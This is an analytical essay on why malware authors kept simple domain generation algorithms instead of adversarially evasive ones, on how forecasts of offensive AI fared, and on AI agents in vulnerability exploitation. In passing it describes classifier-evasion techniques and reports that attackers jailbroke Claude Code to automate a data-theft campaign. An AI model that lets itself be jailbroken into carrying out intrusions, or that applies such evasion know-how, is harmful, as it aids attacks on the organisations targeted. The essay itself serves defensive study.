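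Building domain names from wordlists was not difficult, but few malware families did it. In *Exploiting Statistical and Structural Features for the Detection of Domain Generation Algorithms*, Patsakis and Casino (2019) collected six wordlist families, which they describe as all those known. Rovnix took its words from the US Declaration of Independence. Gozi, a variant of Rovnix, used other public documents, including the text of a software licence. Suppobox joined two words from a list of 384.

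These counts leave out malware that nobody has reverse-engineered. They also give a family that infected a million computers the same weight as one that infected a hundred. Lee and colleagues note that word-based names are fairly rare in real traffic.

### The search for a learned generator

None of these collections identifies a generator from real malware that uses a trained model. Larger totals can mislead because researchers sometimes count generators they invented alongside those from real malware. The dataset in *Intercepting Hail Hydra* (2020) has more than 100 families, "including both real-world and adversarially designed ones". Patsakis and Casino also tested CharBot, two versions of DeceptionDGA and the GAN-based Khaos, all of which came from researchers.

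Whether malware authors have used adversarial techniques depends largely on the definition. Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez use a broad one that requires only an intention to evade a detector and an attempt to imitate legitimate names. They also describe wordlists as a way of evading statistical detection. If malware authors used wordlists for that purpose, they have arguably used adversarial techniques since at least 2013, but without machine learning.

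Some real malware does produce names that resemble legitimate ones. Lee and colleagues found that their own detector missed names such as "osizi-deguq" and "elanat-amys", mostly from the Gazavat family, because they looked like nearby legitimate names such as "qinza-nagano". Generating such names doesn't require a neural network. Apart from the hyphen, the two missed examples alternate vowels and consonants, as do the Simda family's names in Plohmann's 2015 talk, such as "qetyxeg".

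### How many victims had a strict classifier

Malware authors had no reason to disguise their domain names if few infected computers were protected by a detector that would block those names. If this explanation is right, evasive generators should appear once such detectors become common, and first in malware aimed at well-protected organisations.

Suppose that 5% of the 2,000 computers in the fictional botnet are behind a strict classifier, and that the operator has registered one name. At the detection rates that Peck and colleagues measured, ordinary names would reach about 3 of those 100 computers on an average day, and CharBot's names about 94. Switching to CharBot would gain the operator 91 computers, less than 5% of the botnet. If half the computers were behind the classifier, the gain would be 912, and a few days of programming would look much more worthwhile.

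There seems to be no public count of networks that block domains because a classifier flagged them, so we don't know which case is closer to the truth. Some companies certainly used such detectors. Peck and colleagues chose a false positive rate of 0.1% partly because it was common among detectors in practical use. But *Down to earth! Guidelines for DGA-based Malware Detection* (Cebere, Flueren and colleagues, 2024) checked 38 detection papers against nine assumptions that must hold for a detector to be practical, and concluded that most of the approaches "operate on a fragile basis". Defenders may well have never used many of these designs, though security companies' products could be better than the published ones.

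Phishing is a useful comparison because a phishing name has to get past a person who reads it. Wong followed a group that sent phishing links by text message. In 2023 the group began joining words from a list. By early 2025 it was combining brand names and keywords with random endings, and its messages had moved from late deliveries to road tolls and government penalties. So criminals improved their generators within a few years when people were reading the names. They used word lists, and Wong reports no learned model. This is only one group, but it fits the idea that other malware authors saw little benefit in better names.

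### Whether ordinary names worked well enough

Even where detectors were running, simple names may have got through often enough to meet malware authors' needs. If so, malware with simple generators would keep operating, and its authors would change their methods only after losing access to many victims.

EfficientIP saw lookups of generated domains in every month of 2025. The number of infected devices rose over long periods and then held steady at a high level. This is poor evidence that the operators were doing well, because infected computers can keep looking up names after the operators have gone. Those in the Avalanche network did so for years after police dismantled it. The company can also count only the lookups it recognises, so its figures cover malware that at least one detector had caught.

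The security company Forescout reports that 43% of the malware domains in its data expired or ended up in a sinkhole in less than a year. Most of the others presumably lasted longer, which would be plenty of time for many criminals. However, this figure covers fixed malware domains as well as generated ones.

The best support comes from detectors' failures on new families. Drichel and colleagues' robust detector caught under 12% of the names from three such families. A few malware authors had therefore come fairly close to CharBot's result, as far as we know without trying to fool a neural network. Their generators had the advantage of being new, which lasts only until somebody collects samples and retrains the detector.

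### Registering more names instead

An operator who does face a strict classifier could disguise the names, or could simply register more ordinary ones. Suppose that the detector catches each registered name with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *k* names survives is

1 − *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

For ordinary names *p* is 0.9679, so one name has a 3.2% chance of surviving, compared with 94.4% for a CharBot name. The operator needs 89 ordinary names to have at least a 94.4% chance that one or more survives, because 89 is the smallest *k* for which 0.9679<sup>*k*</sup> is no more than 0.0558.

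Infoblox estimated that one bulk buyer paid about $2 a name. At that price, 89 names cost $178, which is cheap for a single campaign. But an operator who needed 89 new names every day would spend about $64,000 a year more than one who registered a single CharBot name a day. CharBot is only 18 kB of code plus a list of websites. Even on these favourable assumptions, buying more names is a sensible substitute only for a short time.

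Operators don't seem to have registered as many as 89 names from a daily list. In a list of 1,000, that would be nearly 9%, but operators had registered only about 1.7 of every 1,000 names in Plohmann's data, excluding takedowns. The data are from 2015, before the first neural detector, so they can't show how operators behaved afterwards.

The calculation also has a serious flaw. It treats a detector's verdicts on names from one malware family as independent, but the same algorithm generated all of those names. A detector that has learned the family's style will catch nearly every name, and one that hasn't may miss most of them. The 96.79% is an average over many families, so it doesn't show this difference.

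Suppose instead that the detector catches 99.9% of the names from 96 of 100 families and 22% of the names from the other four. The average is still about 96.8%. The table gives the chance that at least one registered name survives for an operator whose family we pick at random.

| Ordinary names registered | If all names are independent | If detection depends on the family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
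| 10 | 27.8% | 5.0% |
| 89 | 94.5% | 12.2% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 64.7% |

It would now take over 2,800 ordinary names to match one CharBot name. Even this calculation favours the operator, because it assumes that the detector catches or misses each name in a family independently. If the detector caught either all of a family's names or none, extra names would make no difference.

So 89 is close to the minimum an operator would need, and the true number could be far larger. But an operator needs only one or two names if the detector misses the family, so one whose family is already known would do better to write a new algorithm, which could be just as simple, than to buy hundreds of names from the old one. Operators may have done this instead of disguising their names, which would leave a record much like the archive, with many families and few sophisticated ones.

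### The trouble with putting a neural network in malware

Malware authors might also have avoided learned generators because their size makes them awkward to use. DeepDGA's network takes up at least 6.5 MB, a lot to add to a program that has to arrive unnoticed.

Every infected computer must also produce exactly the names that the operator registered. Ordinary DGAs work with whole numbers, which give the same result on any machine. Neural networks usually work with rounded decimals, and different processors or software may round them slightly differently. This usually doesn't change the name, but if two letters have almost equal scores, it can make one computer choose "a" and another "e". The malware will then look up a name that nobody owns.

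This is a minor problem. Suppose that rounding changes one letter in a million, and that the malware generates 1,000 names of ten letters, each from fresh random numbers. The chance that at least one name on the list is wrong is then about 1%, and the chance that the one name the operator registered is wrong is only 1 in 100,000. An operator could register a second name to be safe, and a competent programmer could avoid the problem by making the network use whole numbers.

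Bulk and rounding can explain why nobody has found a GAN in malware, but not why nobody has found the small evasive generator CharBot. CharBot is far smaller than DeepDGA, has no neural network, and gives the same output on every machine, so neither problem should have kept malware authors from using it. Peck and colleagues thought only its size might stop criminals from adopting it, and concluded that it wouldn't.

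### What a disguise leaves exposed

Making generated names look legitimate doesn't help against a blocklist computed in advance. Peck and colleagues estimate that CharBot can produce about 1.8 billion different names, but a defender who knows the seed has to block only the current day's list. By 2016, Plohmann and colleagues had reimplemented most of the known and active DGAs, so blocklists were probably a bigger danger to many operators than classifiers were.

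If this is why malware authors ignored disguise, we would expect them to have worked on hiding the seed instead. But only two of Plohmann's 40 families had unpredictable seeds in 2015. Such seeds are also inconvenient for operators, but authors still seem more likely to have been doing the minimum than choosing carefully between defences.

Word-based names have another weakness: their words soon repeat, which a defender can detect without taking the malware apart. Suppobox draws two words at a time from its list of 384, so there is about an even chance that some word will repeat within 12 names (an example of the birthday problem). Patsakis and Casino raised an alarm when the same word turned up three times in one computer's failed lookups, and almost all the families they tested reached that point in fewer than 30 lookups. The exception was the second version of Nymaim, which had separate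 lists of 2,450 and 4,387 words. Pereira, Coleman and colleagues (2018), in *Dictionary Extraction and Detection of Algorithmically Generated Domain Names in Passive DNS Traffic*, recovered whole word lists from network traffic.

A malware author who switched from letters to words would have replaced one giveaway with another, the repetition of words. That may be partly why so few switched, although CharBot's names don't have this repetition.

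### Old code and fixed addresses

Malware authors copy from each other and from their own earlier work. If they also copied their generators, different families should share parts and even mistakes, and the mix of generator types should change slowly.

There is good evidence of shared parts. Plohmann labels 11 of the 40 families as using a linear congruential generator, a textbook method that produces each number from the last:

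*X*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = (*aX*<sub>*n*</sub> + *c*) mod *m*

Here *a*, *c* and *m* are fixed, and "mod *m*" means the remainder after division by *m*. The result looks random, but anybody who starts from the same number gets the same sequence. To choose a letter, a program can divide the result by 26 and use the remainder. Seven families, including CryptoLocker and Necurs, apparently divided by 25 instead, so one letter never appears in their names. Plohmann wasn't sure whether this was deliberate. Copying would explain it, but programmers could also make the same mistake independently, since the textbook method is available to everyone.

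Gunter Ollmann, then at the security company Damballa, wrote in 2012 that DGAs were quickly becoming a standard feature of do-it-yourself crimeware kits, and that each criminal tuned the algorithm to suit. The few people who wrote the kits would then have chosen the generator. This explains why old designs survived, but only partly why new ones were so similar. Of Plohmann's 40 DGAs, 25 had surfaced in 2013 or later, so their authors had recent chances to try something else. One successful kit with a more evasive generator could also have spread it as quickly as other kits spread the simple ones.

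Many malware authors didn't use a DGA at all. In *A Taxonomic Overview of Prevalent Malware Communication Strategies*, Enders, Plohmann and Blatt (2024) looked at about 50 of the families most often submitted to the MalwareBazaar collection between October 2022 and February 2024. They reviewed over 2,200 test runs to see how each family found its controller. Of the 49 families in their totals, 43 used a fixed address or domain name, four sent stolen data by email, and two got their instructions through another web service. The only move towards a DGA they mention is Bumblebee's, in 2023.

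This fits the explanation that other channels were better, including the registered DGAs that Infoblox describes. However, the test runs could have missed DGAs in malware that generates names only after its fixed addresses fail, if those addresses worked during the test. QakBot was in the sample and had a DGA in Plohmann's 2015 list, but the later study doesn't mention one. Authors who chose a DGA often relied on it heavily. In 2015, 28 of the 40 families had no other working way to find their controller, so their operators had a lot to lose if a detector blocked the names.

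Low demand for better generators explains why malware authors mostly kept simple ones more than technical difficulty does. Many malware authors had no DGA to improve, and those who had one could reuse old code or write another simple algorithm. We can't say how much of the low demand was due to weak or missing classifiers without knowing how many victims had classifiers.

### Whether evasive generators went unnoticed

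Some criminals may have used evasive generators without anyone noticing. The archive should be fairly good at including these, because it depends on analysts reading code and not on a classifier flagging the names. But analysts first have to decide which malware is worth examining, so they could have missed some.

Plohmann looked for new DGAs in records from 1.2 million test runs of suspicious programs, which had looked up about 960,000 different names. The search removed popular websites and known generated domains, then scored the remaining names by their letter combinations, entropy and length, and by whether the lookup had failed. CharBot's names would probably look harmless by all of these measures except the failed lookups. Such a search is more likely to find simple generators, so the collection may make them seem more common than they are.

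Failed lookups would still be a risk for the criminals. Patsakis and Casino built a filter that raises an alarm when a computer's last five failed lookups share a trait, such as the same number of words or a length of over ten characters. It needed an average of 5.3 lookups to catch CharBot, between 7 and 8 for the DeceptionDGA versions, and 9.5 for Khaos. They present this as quick detection, but failed lookups from their own university set off the same filter after an average of 6.9. About 7% of those names came from DGAs, and most of the rest were typing errors. The filter would therefore have flagged healthy computers about as quickly as infected ones. An evasive generator would leave traces in the traffic, but a busy defender could easily overlook them.

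The 148 families of DGA malware that Lee and colleagues used include no known learned generator. In a random sample, that would imply with 95% confidence that fewer than about 2% of all DGA families have one, but this sample is not random, because analysts see widespread malware much more often than rare malware. A large botnet with an evasive generator would have infected thousands of computers, and somebody would probably have analysed a copy eventually, but a small group that used such a generator against a few targets could have escaped notice for years.

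## What was forecast about learning malware and what has happened

No known malware uses a learned generator, although some forecasters expected criminals to build them. In February 2018, less than two years after DeepDGA, a large group of researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals and governments might misuse AI. Its section on cybersecurity gives DeepDGA as an example of AI used to avoid detection, alongside programs that altered malware and PDF files to get them past detectors. The report acknowledges that researchers built all of these to improve security, and adds that "we expect similar efforts by cybercriminals and state actors in the future".

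Checking a forecast like this means asking separately whether the technique worked, whether attackers adopted it, whether it changed what they could achieve, and when. This forecast was much more accurate about whether the technique would work than about whether attackers would adopt it.

### From a laboratory result to a prediction

The 2018 report describes DeepDGA's names as "indistinguishable from legitimate domains by human and machine observers". This was an exaggeration, at least for machines. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (Li, 2024) reports that three rounds of adversarial training lowered a random forest's AUC from 0.9710 to 0.9319. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen generated name as more suspicious than a randomly chosen legitimate one. It would be 0.5 if the detector couldn't tell them apart at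 all.

The training raised the share of pairs that the forest put in the wrong order from 2.9% to 6.8%, but the forest still ordered 93% correctly. Peck and colleagues' retrained network caught nearly all of DeepDGA's names, which it could not have done if they were indistinguishable from legitimate ones.

The technique was feasible, since detectors did have trouble with DeepDGA's names at low false positive rates, which the AUC hardly reflects. But the 2018 report made it sound much more effective than it was. Bobby Filar, one of DeepDGA's three designers, co-wrote the report, so unfamiliarity with the research can't explain the exaggeration.

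The prediction that criminals would follow rested on two general arguments. One was that AI research spreads quickly, because researchers often publish their code and others reproduce new algorithms within days or weeks. This did not describe adversarial DGAs well, since few of the studies came with code. The other was that attackers want to work faster and find skilled staff expensive and hard to recruit. That is a good reason to automate phishing, but an ordinary DGA already runs by itself, so a learned one would save its operator no work.

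*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also pointed out that attackers could learn from VirusTotal, which checks an uploaded file with more than 60 security tools. An AI system could submit many variants of the same malware and keep those that evaded most of the tools. Attackers did have an incentive to do this, but repeated testing doesn't require AI. Underground services adjust files for criminals without it.

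The report acknowledged that no publicly documented AI-based attack was known, and it warned that its scenarios were not definitive forecasts. But it also said that experts seemed to agree such attacks would come soon if they hadn't already. Its evidence was a 2017 poll of people at the Black Hat security conference, in which 62% expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. The poll came from Cylance, which sold antivirus software based on machine learning and so had an interest in the answer. Three years later the research firm Forrester surveyed 102 cybersecurity organisations, and 49% expected offensive AI to appear within 12 months.

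In 2026, Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez wrote that attackers had already begun to use adversarial techniques, but they cited no case. Over ten years, researchers had gone from testing such techniques in an experiment to expecting attackers to use them, and then to stating that attackers did. The generators in known malware changed little during that time.

### Forecasters who expected less

In *Automating Cyber Attacks*, Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues (2020) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned against inferring what attackers will do from what is possible. They concluded that attackers were "less likely to apply machine learning techniques than many expect" and would switch only if machine learning was simpler, cheaper or more effective than the automated tools they already had.

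Conventional attack tools were already very good. The NotPetya attack of 2017 used a common password-stealing program and a known software flaw to do billions of dollars of damage. Buchanan and colleagues saw no reason for anyone seeking that kind of destruction to use a more complicated method. They described Conficker's DGA as another success of ordinary automation, and doubted that machine learning would greatly affect how quickly skilled attackers could build botnets or how large those botnets could be.

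They also expected a shortage of data to hold attackers back. To blend in with a network's normal traffic, an attacker needs examples of that traffic, and usually has to break into the network to get them. By then the attacker may have enough access not to need machine learning. Another obstacle was that few people understood both machine learning and hacking.

Adversarial DGAs help test these explanations, because neither obstacle applies to all of them. Lists of popular websites are public, and CharBot requires no knowledge of machine learning. As far as anyone knows, malware authors still didn't adopt it. The remaining explanation is that existing methods were good enough, which Apruzzese and colleagues also later favoured.

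Buchanan and colleagues expected machine learning to make evasion "significantly easier". They cited a 2016 experiment in which a genetic algorithm changed malicious files until detectors accepted them. This doesn't contradict their doubts about adoption, because a method can become easier and still be more trouble than the alternative. They acknowledged that attackers might turn to machine learning if ordinary automation stopped working or machine learning became more accessible.

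They were less cautious about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. It might let software plan its own route through a network. They called the effect on hacking speculative but thought it imprudent to rule out a usable system within the next few years. Despite their scepticism, they based this prediction partly on success in games, arguing that experts had underestimated the technique before. Some had expected computers to need another decade to beat the best human players at Go, but it took less than two years.

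The following year, Musser and Garriott (2021) examined the defender's side in *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, written for the same centre. They accepted that GANs could, in research, get malicious traffic past many detectors, but expected machine learning to bring incremental gains and no clear overall advantage to attackers or defenders. The exception was phishing and other deception, where they expected attackers to benefit soon. They called their conclusions "preliminary, not predictive" and excluded major breakthroughs from most of them, so the conclusions are sensible as advice but almost impossible to prove wrong.

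*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) recounts a study by Mirsky and colleagues, first released in July 2021, which identified 33 ways that AI could help attackers. The 22 experts who scored these threats ranked generating web domains fifth from the bottom. They rated stealth the least threatening category overall, perhaps because an attacker can't rehearse inside the defender's network and so risks being caught. Impersonation ranked highest.

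Of these forecasts, this is the closest to a judgement on adversarial DGAs in particular, and it has held up well. But the experts were rating how serious each threat was, not predicting how many criminals would use it.

### What attackers have done with AI

In the earliest clear criminal case that Buchanan and colleagues describe, from 2019, a fraudster used a generative model to copy the voice of a British energy company's chief executive and persuaded an employee to transfer $243,000. The criminal probably couldn't have imitated the voice without the model, but the imitation had to deceive a person, not a detector. Buchanan and colleagues also mention speculation that the Emotet botnet used machine learning to recognise honeypots, decoy computers that defenders set up to study attacks. Nobody had confirmed this, but if true, it was an early example of malware using a learned model to avoid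 being studied.

Language models made AI much more accessible, which was one of the two conditions that Buchanan and colleagues had set. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a legal paper on civilians who take part in cyberattacks, cites Microsoft's 2024 finding that Forest Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group, had used commercial language models to prepare operations. The paper treats this as proof that AI in the conflict is "operational rather than speculative". The finding supports that description for the preparation of attacks, but it is not evidence of malware that learns to evade a detector.

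*SoK*, a 2025 survey of offensive AI by Schroer, Apruzzese and colleagues, reported "more and more evidence" that it was being used. Apruzzese and Hyrum Anderson had played down sophisticated attacks in an earlier paper about attackers who don't compute gradients. The two positions are compatible, because a criminal can use AI to write a phishing email without calculating how to fool a spam filter.

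The largest step became public on 13 November 2025, when Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, in a campaign to steal data. According to *Never let a Good Sputnik Moment go to Waste*, a blog post about the report, the campaign had up to 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers had built a framework in which Claude directed a set of agents and off-the-shelf hacking tools. People chose the targets and authorised the attacks, while AI did 80% to 90% of the work. A few of the attacks apparently succeeded.

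*The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes this as apparently the first publicly known case of AI autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets. It adds that the operation's impact is unknown.

By these accounts, the model mainly saved labour. If the 80% to 90% is a share of working time and staff time was the bottleneck, the team could have attacked five to ten times as many targets as before. Thirty targets would have taken as much human work as three to six did previously. Buchanan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that attackers would probably think a tool worth adopting if it removed 80% of the work of writing a targeted phishing email. This model seems to have reached the same figure for a much larger part of an attack.

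The attackers did have to get past one machine-learning system, Claude itself, but they did so in order to use it. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) reports that they jailbroke Claude Code, meaning they got it to do things its developer had trained it to refuse.

### How the forecasts scored

The table lists a verdict for each of the five forecasts specific enough to check. The evidence for the last two is the 2025 campaign.

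| Forecast | Did it work? | Did attackers adopt it? | Did it matter? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals and states will make efforts like DeepDGA (*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*) | Yes, in laboratories | Not in any known DGA | No sign of it for DGAs | No deadline given |
| Attackers will use AI within 12 months (62% of those polled in 2017) | Yes | Yes, for voice fraud | $243,000 in one case | 2019, about a year late |
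| Attackers will use machine learning less than many expect (Buchanan and colleagues) | Does not apply | Right for DGAs, less so once language models arrived | Existing tools were often enough | Held for several years |
| Software may plan its own attacks within a few years (Buchanan and colleagues) | Largely, with a language model | Yes | A few break-ins, harm unknown | Five years |
| Automation of a whole attack is a future risk (CNAS) | Nearly, with people approving steps | Yes | A few break-ins, harm unknown | Seven weeks |

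The last forecast is from September 2025, when the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers (CNAS 2025). It named the automation of every stage of an attack as one of three developments that could reverse this. Anthropic published its report seven weeks later. The forecast was right about the direction, but readers who expected such automation to be several years away had very little time to prepare.

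Mirsky and colleagues concluded in 2021 that AI was "not mature enough to create agents able to carry on attacks" without human supervision and help. The 2025 campaign doesn't strictly contradict them, because people still supervised it. But anyone who had relied on their conclusion to predict the next five years would have been badly surprised.

Forecasters expected adversarial machine learning in malware too early, and some expected agents that could do most of an attacker's work to arrive later than they did. I put more weight on the first finding because criminals had about ten years to adopt an adversarial DGA, while the second finding rests mainly on one campaign.

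Several of these verdicts depend on how generously one reads the forecast. The 2017 poll was about a year early if voice fraud counts as an AI attack. If only a largely autonomous intrusion counts, the same 12-month forecast repeated every summer from 2017 would have been wrong eight times before being right. The 2018 report's expectation of "similar efforts" has no deadline, so it can't be proved wrong. Its broader prediction of more numerous and varied attacks applied only "absent preparation", so a quiet decade could equally mean that defences were good or that the forecast was wrong.

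The record of what attackers did is also selective. Lawfare points out that Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign only because it ran on the company's own platform, which a team monitors for abuse. A group running an openly available model on its own computers would have avoided that monitoring. The three accounts of the campaign all rely on Anthropic's report, so they describe a single case, as reported by a company with a commercial interest in how people see its model and its security.

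Some uses of AI may leave no sign in the evidence defenders have. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* noted that it can be hard to tell from a successful phishing campaign whether AI, people or simple automation wrote the messages. Ordinary DGAs are easier to check, because an analyst can read the generator. But a criminal with a registered DGA could already be using a neural network to invent the names without leaving any trace of it on a victim's computer.

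## Whether the same pattern should be expected of AI agents

The DGA contest is a single case. Forecasters often estimate a new case from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and the estimate is less reliable when the resemblance is weak. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, uses tools and reacts to the results. It can work on almost any part of an attack or a defence, while a DGA only generates domain names.

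Most measurements of AI agents in security concern vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an attacker break in or do damage. An attacker takes advantage of a flaw with code or data called an exploit, and a defender removes the flaw with a patch. Tens of thousands of published flaws get a CVE number each year, while there are only a handful of adversarial DGAs to count.

### What happens when both sides invest more

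AI agents could improve both attack and defence, and it isn't obvious which side would gain. The offense–defense balance is the relative cost of attacking successfully and of preventing a successful attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that this ratio can change as both sides spend more, often in the attacker's favour at first and in the defender's later. Some other authors treat the ratio as fixed, so that if $3 million of attack is just enough to beat $1 million of defence, $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million.

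One of their models concerns zero-days, flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose that a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*. The expected number of zero-days is

*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

The model assumes that the two sides search independently, that no new flaws appear, and that a flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender has found it. The last assumption is important because defenders often find flaws that nobody fixes for months. If they fix only a share *f* of what they find, *fD* replaces *D* in the formula. The table gives the number of flaws left to the attacker when *N* is 100 and both sides find the same number.

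| Flaws each side finds | Defenders fix all they find | They fix three quarters | They fix one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 31 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 29 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 25 | 88 |

In the second column, better searching helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and after that it helps the defender. In the last column, it helps the attacker throughout. The switch comes when each side finds *N*/(2*f*) flaws, which is less than *N* only if *f* is more than a half. So in this model, better tools for finding flaws eventually favour defenders only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find.

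Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce the pattern. First, an attack fails at any point that the defender fully protects. Second, the defender can fully protect every point with enough investment. Third, if the defender invests less, the attacker can find gaps. Fourth, the attack as a whole needs to succeed at only one point.

The Avalanche takedown met all four conditions, with domain names as the points, because the investigators could get every name blocked. A string-only classifier doesn't meet the second condition, because no amount of spending lets it block all generated names without also blocking legitimate ones that look the same. It is more like missile defence, which Garfinkel and Dafoe give as a counterexample. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, so when both sides fire more missiles, more get through.

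They also considered automated searches for flaws and judged the short-term effect to be ambiguous. Better tools might help attackers first, but if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, defenders benefit.

All of this requires defenders to invest, and a small clinic doesn't become safer because a bank can afford better tools. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations with outdated security, points out that an attacker who invests at all will have an advantage over a defender who doesn't.

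Defenders can also respond to more attacks by adding layers of defence. If each layer independently stops 90% of attempts, three layers let through one in 1,000 and four let through one in 10,000, so one more layer cancels out a tenfold increase in attacks. This calculation holds only if the layers fail for different reasons, and an agent that learns from each failed attempt may find a weakness that they share. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the relative speed of attackers and defenders matters much more than the number of attacks. It adds that defenders can slow things down, for instance by requiring human approval for risky actions or by locking accounts.

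An article from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that it makes sense to discuss the balance between attack and defence only for specific operations with specific goals, between specific adversaries. The same caution applies to comparing domain names with software flaws.

### Comparing domain names with software flaws

| Feature | Generated domain names | Software flaws | What AI agents change |
|---|---|---|---|
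| Cost of an attempt | Almost nothing | Skilled work | Much lower, for both sides |
| Feedback to the attacker | A failed lookup, with no explanation | The program's behaviour on the attacker's own computer | The attacker learns faster |
| Tolerance for false alarms | Defenders can't block many legitimate names | Developers can't check many mistaken reports | More reports to check |
| Defender's private data | Traffic logs | Unpublished code and early access to new models | A temporary lead for defenders |
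| Alternative routes | Registered DGAs, fixed addresses | Old flaws, stolen passwords, phishing | Most routes get cheaper |
| Who must deploy the fix | A few registries or security companies | Everyone who runs the software | Little, unless agents also install patches |

The DGA case is least useful for predicting how much work AI agents could save attackers, because a learned domain generator would save its operator none. Finding and exploiting a new flaw, however, takes skill and time, and an agent can greatly reduce how much of both an attacker needs. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents can be effective without being expert hackers, because an attacker can profitably run many of them in parallel.

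Attackers also benefit more from feedback than they did with DGAs. Many programs are free to download, so an attacker can try an exploit thousands of times in private. Agents can make good use of this because they can run the program, read the error and try again. But if the software runs only on the defender's servers, every attempt risks detection.

False alarms are a burden for defenders in both cases. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026), the lead developer of the widely used download tool curl, quotes an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers review them at half an hour each cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. An attacker who ran the same scan could try the most promising findings and ignore the rest.

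Defenders of open-source software have little private data, because anyone can read the code, and their fixes can help attackers. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that developers have added to a project's main code but not to the version that people have installed. Such gaps have gone from very hard to very easy to find. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's similar argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit before most users have the patch.

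Attackers have plenty of alternatives to new flaws, just as malware authors had alternatives to better domain names. Cisco Talos (2026) found that about 24% of the exploited flaws it was tracking dated from 2024 or earlier. Old flaws still work partly because every organisation has to install its own patches. According to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of the telecoms company Verizon's annual report on data breaches, in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. In the Avalanche case, by contrast, a registry could block a domain name for everybody at once.

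### Attackers may again choose the cheapest adequate method

One view is that criminals will use agents to do more of what already works and leave sophisticated methods to researchers. This happened with DGAs, and Verizon's report suggests that it was still happening in early 2026. It compared the requests 793 attackers had made to AI systems with a catalogue of known malware. According to the blog jcmunera, the median technique already appeared in 55 known malware examples, and less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted observations involved techniques with at most one known example.

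*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that some of these results came from Anthropic's own investigations. Those results therefore probably cover attackers the company had noticed, and unusual techniques may be harder to notice. Verizon warned that its assessment might already be out of date (CGTN, 2026). The data don't cover Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding flaws.

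Figures on exploited flaws cover a much larger group of attackers. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), written for the security company VulnCheck, found that the number of published flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number newly known to have been exploited rose by only 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025.

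This suggests that a shortage of flaws had not been holding most attackers back. It fits the DGA episode, in which malware authors ignored published evasive generators. But Garrity warns that exploitation often comes months or years after publication, so attackers could still use many of the flaws from early 2026.

Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws reported as found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. Defenders found and reported most of these flaws, so the figure measures how often attackers used defenders' discoveries, not how many flaws attackers found with AI and kept to themselves.

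### Agents may make sophisticated methods cheap

On the opposing view, attackers still choose the easiest method that works, but AI agents will change which method that is. If a criminal can get a new exploit by asking an agent for one, there is less reason to keep using an old one. Malware authors never faced quite this choice with DGAs, because CharBot was already easy to implement and most of them had no use for it. The DGA episode is therefore better evidence about attackers who don't need a new method than about attackers who want one but lack the resources to get it.

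Agents can already do much of the technical work. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, gave three AI systems the same 209 published memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Each system had to both attack and repair every flaw.

| System | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 (96%) | 178 (85%) |
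| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 (80%) | 120 (57%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 (77%) | 175 (84%) |

An attack counted as successful if it reproduced the observable signs of the flaw, such as a crash, and the systems received diagnostic information about the crash beforehand. Taking control of a computer is usually much harder than crashing a program. The flaws were also public, so the solutions might have been in a model's training data. To avoid this problem, Heldt and colleagues tested seven systems in five environments whose flaws had no published solutions. Attack scores were much lower there, averaging 0.19 to 0.60 out of 1 depending on the environment.

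Real attackers seem to have become faster. Garrity reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers figures from another company, Rapid7, that suggest much shorter times. The two companies presumably count different flaws.

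*OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in a free medical records system on 8 November 2026, and that attackers were exploiting five of them within 24 hours. Over the next 23 days, VulnCheck's decoy servers recorded more than 1,000 attacks, all from 12 internet addresses.

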